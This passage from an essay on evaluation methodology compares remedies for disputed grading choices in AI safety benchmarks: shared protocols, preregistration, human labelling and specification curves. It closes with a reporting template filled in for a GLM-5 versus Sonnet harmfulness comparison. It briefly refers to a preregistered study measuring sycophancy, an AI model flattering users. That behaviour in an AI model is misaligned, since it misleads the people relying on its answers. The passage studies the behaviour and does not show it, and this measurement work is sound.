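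That reply works less well when the result depends on the disputed choice. The curve for GLM-5 and Sonnet shows that people who disagree about the grading method will also disagree about the models. They can use the curve to see what they need to argue about, but they can't settle who is right by adding more specifications.

### Simpler remedies

One alternative is for everyone to use the same protocol. If 50 developers each report a range over their own list of prompts and judges, a buyer can't compare their models. With a shared protocol, each developer runs one test, and none can pick the settings that suit its own model. Any error that affects all models equally also cancels out when people compare scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested reasoning models under one set-up, several claimed gains shrank or vanished.

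A shared protocol makes scores comparable, but the order of the models may still depend on the protocol. A standard based on claim-by-claim grading would place GLM-5 below Sonnet for safety, and its users would not learn that whole-answer grading puts the two level. The standard's maintainers could check for this by running a specification curve whenever they set or revise the protocol, and then publish which differences between models hold across protocols. Developers would still need only one run each.

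Another option is to preregister a single analysis. Its p-value has the usual meaning, because the researchers could not have chosen the analysis after seeing the data. Readers get one clear answer, and the researchers have to decide in advance which method they think is best. Gringras's study gives a good reason to do this. It used a keyword program instead of the better method named in its registered plan, and returning to that method removed several false findings.

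Registering a plan can also commit researchers to a mistake. The questions that Gringras first registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so the study needed a new benchmark and an addendum to the plan. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole specification curve to avoid relying on one analysis. Researchers can still name one specification as the main analysis.

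The most ambitious alternative is to find out which measure is right. This can't be done from Zhang's 28,812 verdicts without human labels, and another 12 wordings would not have helped. People could label the GLM-5 and Sonnet answers on which the 12 sets of instructions disagree, along with a sample of the rest to catch shared mistakes. They could then probably tell which grading method was closer to their own judgement. The other method's results would be errors and would not belong on the curve.

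For judges and answer-reading programs, the next few hundred dollars are usually better spent on this than on more specifications. It can't settle value judgements, such as how many mild harms equal a severe one, and careful labellers will still disagree about some answers.

The remedies work best together. Researchers can validate the choices that have a right answer, register a main specification, and draw a curve over the choices that remain open. Hullman takes a similar position. She values multiverse analysis as a way to acknowledge uncertainty, but not as a way to avoid hard decisions about what to measure.

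### A reporting template

The template below fits on one page. The right-hand column fills it in for the comparison of GLM-5 and Sonnet, using Zhang's data.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The comparison, and whether it concerns size, sign or ranking | GLM-5 gives more harmful answers than Sonnet (sign) |
| Main specification | The one chosen before seeing results, and why | None named |
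| Choices varied | The options for each choice, the number of specifications run, and any left out | Two grading methods, with or without an expert role, three wordings each; all 12 run |
| Choices held fixed | Everything that every specification shares | 400 requests, one answer each at temperature zero; Sonnet as judge, including of its own answers; unreadable verdicts dropped |
| Results | The main result, median, range and count of each sign | Median +1.65 pp, range −1.8 to +7.2; nine positive, one zero, two negative |
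| Choice that matters most | Results grouped by that choice | Average +3.75 pp claim by claim, +0.05 pp for whole answers |
| Chance | Interval for the main result, test-retest disagreement, joint test | None of these reported; in 84% of random redraws of the requests, at least two sets of instructions disagreed about the order |
| Validity | Human labels, and the number of raw answers that people read | No human labels |
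| Conclusion | A sentence that holds for every specification it covers | With Sonnet as judge, GLM-5 has the higher rate under all six claim-by-claim instructions; whole-answer grading shows no consistent difference |
| Files | Answers, verdicts, full instructions and code | Judge instructions and analysis code released |
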